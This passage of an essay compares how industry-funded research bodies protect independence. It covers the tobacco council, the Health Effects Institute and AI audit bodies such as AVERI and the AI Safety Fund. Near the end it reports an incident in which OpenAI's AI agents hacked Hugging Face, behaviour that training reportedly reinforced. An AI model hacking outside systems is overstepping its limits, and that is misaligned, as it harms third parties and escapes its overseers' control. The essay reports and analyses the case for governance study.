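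Advisers who gained from accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the incentive was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice once they knew about the incentive, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses averaged about $14 with an unconflicted adviser, $17 with a secret conflict and $18 with a disclosed one, and disclosure left them worse off and the advisers better off.

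The researchers offer two explanations. An adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, as a seller raises the asking price before haggling. An adviser may also feel that bias is fair once the listener has been warned. In the mortgage example in the section on federal rules, an agency that knows a bank paid for a nonprofit's comment can correct for it exactly, but this assumes the nonprofit writes the same comment whether or not the agency knows about the bank. If disclosure makes the nonprofit bolder, for either reason, the agency will correct for too little.

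The coin experiment resembles policy advice only loosely. The advisers were strangers who would not meet the estimators again, and they had no reputation to protect. But a scholar who exaggerates in print can lose standing with colleagues, and a think tank that discloses a grant expects to testify again. The advisers also could not refuse the incentive the experimenters assigned them.

In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein ran three experiments with real money in which advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Many declined the conflict when they would have had to disclose it, apparently because they did not want others to see them as biased, and their advice improved as a result.

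Something similar happened when two organisations left OpenAI's coalition on learning who was paying for it. They were able to leave because they had their own work and donors. An analyst at a think tank that relies on one funder often has no such choice, so the effect of a disclosure notice is closer to that in the coin experiment. It warns the reader but leaves the pressure on the analyst in place, and might even encourage a stronger claim. A notice in the finished report also comes too late to change the terms of the grant. A rule that the think tank must publish those terms, including any right to see drafts, gives its director a reason to refuse bad ones while the contract is still being negotiated.

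## Two research bodies paid for by industry and what AI bodies have copied

Disclosure warns readers about a funder, but the funder can still choose the researcher, read drafts and refuse the next grant. Pooled funding aims to remove those powers by having several payers contribute to a body that none of them controls and that decides how to spend the money. Two American organisations have taken industry money while promising this kind of independence. Cigarette makers paid for the Council for Tobacco Research until the late 1990s. The Health Effects Institute studies air pollution with money from vehicle makers and from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates them.

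### The Council for Tobacco Research

By the early 1950s researchers were finding links between smoking and cancer. Tobacco Tactics, a University of Bath project that monitors the tobacco industry, reports in *Influencing Science Case Studies* that the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton advised cigarette companies to say more research was needed instead of denying the findings. On this advice, the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. Tobacco Tactics says the committee looked for causes of cancer other than smoking, an early case of industrial distraction.

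The committee promised its grantees "complete scientific freedom", according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*. Under its stated rules, a board of scientific advisers chose independent researchers, and nobody was to try to influence their work. By 1998 the board had 14 members. The Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco funds school research* reported that the University of Minnesota alone had done millions of dollars' worth of studies for the council since 1956. SourceWatch, a wiki that campaigns against corporate influence, objects that the companies had no need to interfere if they picked friendly scientists who wanted the next grant.

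Other critics accepted that this board, which funded basic science, was independent, but complained to the Minnesota Daily about the council's "special projects", which industry lawyers controlled through an informal second board. In its proposed findings for the government's racketeering case against the cigarette companies, the US Justice Department (2003) argued that lawyers recommended which special projects to approve and that the companies accepted their recommendations. The Committee of Counsel, a group of the companies' senior lawyers, received reports on the projects. The department discussed the projects under the same heading as the development of witnesses, which suggests that it saw them partly as preparation for lawsuits.

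Those were one party's claims, but in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken the racketeering law. The Center for Public Integrity's *Philip Morris uses chemical industry consultants to perpetuate light cigarette myth* says her opinion set out a joint strategy to mislead the public. The opinion quoted a 1972 memo, reproduced on SourceWatch, in which a Tobacco Institute publicist described the industry's strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* lists her finding that the companies had "concealed and suppressed research data" on nicotine addiction. That finding does not show that the council's university grantees hid anything.

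A scientist with a grant from the council's board could therefore say truthfully that nobody had interfered. Such grants gave the council a good reputation, which also helped the special projects because they carried its name. Another document from the litigation, available on the Justice Department's website, includes the questions of whether the council had properly disclosed the special projects and whether it had censored research. Minnesota also named the council as a defendant alongside the cigarette makers, according to the Minnesota District Court's *Report of Special Master*. The council closed after the companies settled with the states in 1998.

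### Who controls the Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute also began in a period of distrust. From 1977, the Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions, but the companies and the EPA distrusted each other's science. Greenbaum (2022), in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, calls the result "dueling, defensive science". The EPA's administrator and the heads of the companies looked for an alternative, and the institute opened in 1980. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, was its founding chair and stayed until 2001.

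The sponsors' greatest power is over who sits on the board of directors. The EPA and the main industry sponsors must both agree to its members, so either side can block a candidate it considers partisan. When the Health Effects Institute added two directors in 2020, both groups of sponsors approved them before the board voted, according to the institute's *Announcements* (2020).

The board then appoints two scientific committees without asking the sponsors. The Research Committee decides what to study and publishes a call for proposals. A panel of specialists rates the applications, and the committee chooses among them, sometimes requesting changes to the plan or budget. The board checks that the selection was fair before it approves the grants, according to Participedia, a database of public participation methods. When a study ends, the Review Committee assesses the results, so the people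 who chose a project do not also judge it.

The institute publishes every result, favourable or not, with the Review Committee's commentary. Researchers may also publish in journals, but they must report every analysis they ran to the institute. This works against selective reporting, as trial registration does in medicine. The sponsors cannot block a report because they have no role in selecting, overseeing or reviewing the studies. The institute takes no policy positions because its board feared that people would read later results as support for a position it had already taken.

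In 2000 the EPA supplied about half the money and 28 companies supplied the other half. An average company therefore provided less than 2% of the budget and could do little damage by leaving, though the EPA could do far more.

Greenbaum was the institute's president, so he had an interest in presenting it well, and the separation he describes is incomplete. Sponsors help set the research priorities every five years and supply some outside reviewers. Of the 21 people the institute thanked for reviewing its energy research in 2025, one worked for ExxonMobil, one for the American Petroleum Institute and one for the EPA, all of which support the institute. A reviewer employed by an oil company has a conflict of interest in a study of gas wells, although the Review Committee's own members do not come from sponsors.

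### The reanalysis of two air pollution studies

In 1997 the EPA set new limits on fine particles, those less than 2.5 micrometres across. It relied on two studies that had followed large groups of adults for years and compared death rates between more and less polluted cities. Industry groups and members of Congress questioned the methods, and some demanded that the researchers publish their data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality. Harvard University and the American Cancer Society, which held the data, asked the institute to arrange an independent check.

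The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how the institute limited both sides' influence. Its board appointed an expert panel, which held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team received the confidential data. Interested parties, including industry, could suggest questions early on, but a separate scientific panel reviewed the results. The institute published the original researchers' comments in the same volume.

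| | Harvard Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Cities | 6 | 154, of which 50 had fine particle data |
| Period | 14 to 16 years from the mid-1970s | 1982 to 1989 |
| Extra mortality in the most polluted city compared with the least, original study | 26% | 17% |
| The same figure in the reanalysis | 28% | 18% |

Krewski's team first audited a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. It found a few errors, none of which changed the results much. It could not audit the Cancer Society's air quality data, so it built its own data set from historical measurements and got essentially the same answer.

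The team then tested whether the link between pollution and death held when they changed the analysis. Adding exercise, lung function and marital status made no material difference. Other changes weakened the link but did not remove it. In the Six Cities data, the association dropped substantially when the team allowed for the general decline in pollution during the study, but it stayed statistically significant. In the Cancer Society data, neighbouring cities tended to have similar pollution and similar death rates, so they were not fully independent evidence. Correcting for this reduced the estimates.

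The results for sulfur dioxide were the hardest to reconcile with the original interpretation. The gas had its own association with mortality, and including it reduced the apparent effect of fine particles. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. The institute's review panel agreed and added that no single study of this kind can establish cause.

The critics could no longer claim that the numbers were unreliable, and the EPA learned that its chosen pollutant might not be the only cause of harm. But the case was a weaker test of the institute's independence than it looks. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the findings threatened to cost the operators of fossil-fuel power plants money, whereas the institute's industry sponsors made vehicles and engines. Sulfur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal and oil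 in power stations and factories, so the finding about it would have suited car makers.

The reanalysis also did not end the dispute. The Fox News opinion column *The EPA's Secret Science* complained that the Cancer Society had sent 70,000 volunteers to question their friends, relatives and neighbours, and that nobody had verified the answers. An audit can catch copying mistakes but cannot show that people told the truth. Still, wrong answers about exercise would create a false link to pollution only if they were more or less common in dirtier cities. Harvard researchers later revisited the Six Cities work and reaffirmed it, though Harvard had also produced the original.

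A more recent study is a better test of whether vehicle makers can influence the institute's findings. A team led by Perry Hystad of Oregon State University concluded that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborn babies. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says that this adds to the evidence in favour of such limits. The limits apply to the products of 19 companies that sponsor the institute.

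### The institute's finances

According to the Health Effects Institute's accounts, EPA grants for its main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of the combined total fell from 45% to 30%. EPA contracts for energy research more than doubled over the same year, so the agency still supplied over half of the institute's revenue. But an agency that can move its money between subjects can affect which questions get studied.

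The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received, after a $2.2 million deficit the year before. Its remaining net assets of $5.9 million would cover a little over two more years of deficits at that rate.

The institute's evidence may also matter less to its largest sponsor, the EPA. In January 2026 the agency said it would stop calculating the monetary value of better health when setting air pollution limits (Feldscher 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). The institute's independence protects what its researchers can publish, but the EPA decides how to use their findings.

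### AVERI's rule on company money

The council and the institute both took money from several companies and had boards of respected scientists, so neither feature explains why they turned out differently. The industry's regulator also funded the institute, which selected all its studies through the same process and had to publish the results. The council's funders shared an interest in selling cigarettes, and their lawyers had a separate channel for the research they wanted.

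AI developers mostly test their own models, sometimes with outside help they arrange. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many outside assessors are small and can become dependent on the companies they assess. Some assessors used to work at those companies and may still own shares they cannot yet sell.

Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote independent audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for two years of work. AVERI refuses cash from the companies that build the most advanced models and from their executives. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research digest from MINT Research,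 reports that AVERI accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

Credits put less pressure on AVERI than cash would, because it cannot pay salaries with them. But AVERI may need them to test a company's models, and that company could stop supplying them after a critical report. Six suppliers would not help much, because AVERI cannot use OpenAI credits to test Google's models. Company control of access is a problem here, as it is in research on social media.

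AVERI's cash donors have their own interests. They include Coefficient Giving, which funds many groups that favour AI safety rules, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for auditors to check. Some non-executive employees of AI companies have also donated. Brundage names the main donors in *The Launch of AVERI* and says that none provides a majority of the funding.

AVERI also takes positions on policy, which the Health Effects Institute refuses to do. It endorsed the Illinois bill that became SB 315, a law requiring the largest AI developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. If AVERI later reports that audits work, opponents of the law can point out that AVERI endorsed it.

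In August 2026 AVERI reported on a pilot test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for which it took no payment. Encrypted hardware hid AVERI's questions from Google and the model's internal workings from AVERI, and some of Google's code was also closed to inspection. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. The pilot was meant to demonstrate the method, so the missing score is not evidence of a bad result. Under the Health Effects Institute's rules, however, the score would have been published whether it was good or bad.

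For audits on a larger scale, Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Barring companies from selecting their auditors matters even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a company's safeguards are inadequate, and each of five auditors independently has a 20% chance of missing the problem. If a regulator assigns one at random, the company wrongly passes 20% of the time. If the company can consult all five and hire the most lenient, it wrongly passes 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of the time. SB 315 requires developers to commission audits, which leaves room for this kind of selection unless later rules prevent it.

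Unlike AVERI, FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, charges AI companies for its services so that it does not subsidise them. In *We are committed to transparency*, it promises strict safeguards and openness about its contracts. AVERI's donors paid for work that may have been useful to Google, whereas FAR.AI has paying clients it could lose.

### The AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's grant

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In October 2023 it announced the AI Safety Fund, which has a total of more than $10 million for outside research. The Health Effects Institute spends more than that in a single year. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists the four companies as funders, along with the Patrick J. McGovern and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

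At first the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* called this independent administration, but Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund* reported that the advisory committee included representatives of AI companies. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund itself since then, so the companies that pay for the research now belong to the body that distributes the money. This moves the fund away from the Health Effects Institute's design, though nothing suggests that the Forum has used it as the tobacco lawyers used special projects.

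A single company can also promise researchers freedom to publish, as OpenAI did with its grant for research on AI and children's safety, but the company still chose the subject and the recipient.

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the work | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette makers | Scientific board, or industry lawyers for special projects | Disputed in court |
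| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers, mainly | Committee appointed without sponsors' approval | All results, with a review |
| AVERI | Foundations, individuals and an insurer, with credits from AI companies | AVERI, if the company grants access | Method of the Gemini pilot, but no score |
| AI Safety Fund | Four AI companies and philanthropies | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | No publication rule on the fund's page |
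| OpenAI's grant on children's safety | OpenAI | Researchers, within OpenAI's subject | Negative findings too, by promise |

### Whether pooled money narrows the questions

Critics can object that pooled funding protects a study's findings from funders' influence but not the choice of what to study. Pooling works best when the funders disagree. For example, Nvidia and Anthropic would each have reason to stop the other from steering a joint fund for research on chip exports. Like the cigarette makers, the AI Safety Fund's four companies compete with one another but share an interest in avoiding costly rules, and pooling their money does not remove that interest.

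The fund's call for proposals that closed in January 2025 covered cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped" projects on urgent obstacles to safety research. These are serious subjects, and a small fund may achieve more by concentrating on a few. But they don't include AI's effect on jobs, discrimination by existing systems, or whether developers should be liable for harm, so researchers would have to seek funding for those subjects elsewhere, however fairly the fund judged applications.

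The Health Effects Institute has a similar limitation, since its sponsors help write its research plan and it does not study what pollution limits should be. Its advantage is that the regulator also contributes questions. No government agency pays into the AI Safety Fund, and its philanthropic donors are a weaker counterweight to industry because they cannot make rules.

A company can also limit what a study covers without giving a grant. In August 2026 three researchers published an independent review, through the AI testing organisation METR, of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. They spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed events from about 1,300 transcripts. MINT Research reports that the scope the reviewers agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose during training. They therefore could not examine one of the most important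 causes, since OpenAI's own account said that training had reinforced some of the bad behaviour.

There is very little evidence on whether any of these AI arrangements changes research findings. AVERI is less than a year old, and the AI Safety Fund has completed only two rounds of grants. Nobody appears to have compared its grantees' findings with those of similar researchers who took no company money. Even the Health Effects Institute's reputation rests mostly on individual cases such as the reanalysis, not on a systematic comparison like Oostrom's study of drug trials.

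AI researchers could still copy the reanalysis. The training question in the Hugging Face case would be a good subject, because OpenAI holds the data and outsiders have good reason to want an independent answer. An outside board would choose a team by competition, give it the confidential training records and publish the result. But OpenAI would have to agree. Harvard and the American Cancer Society shared their data because critics were attacking their findings and an independent check could vindicate them. A company that expects an unfavorable result has no such reason to cooperate unless a law or a customer requires it.
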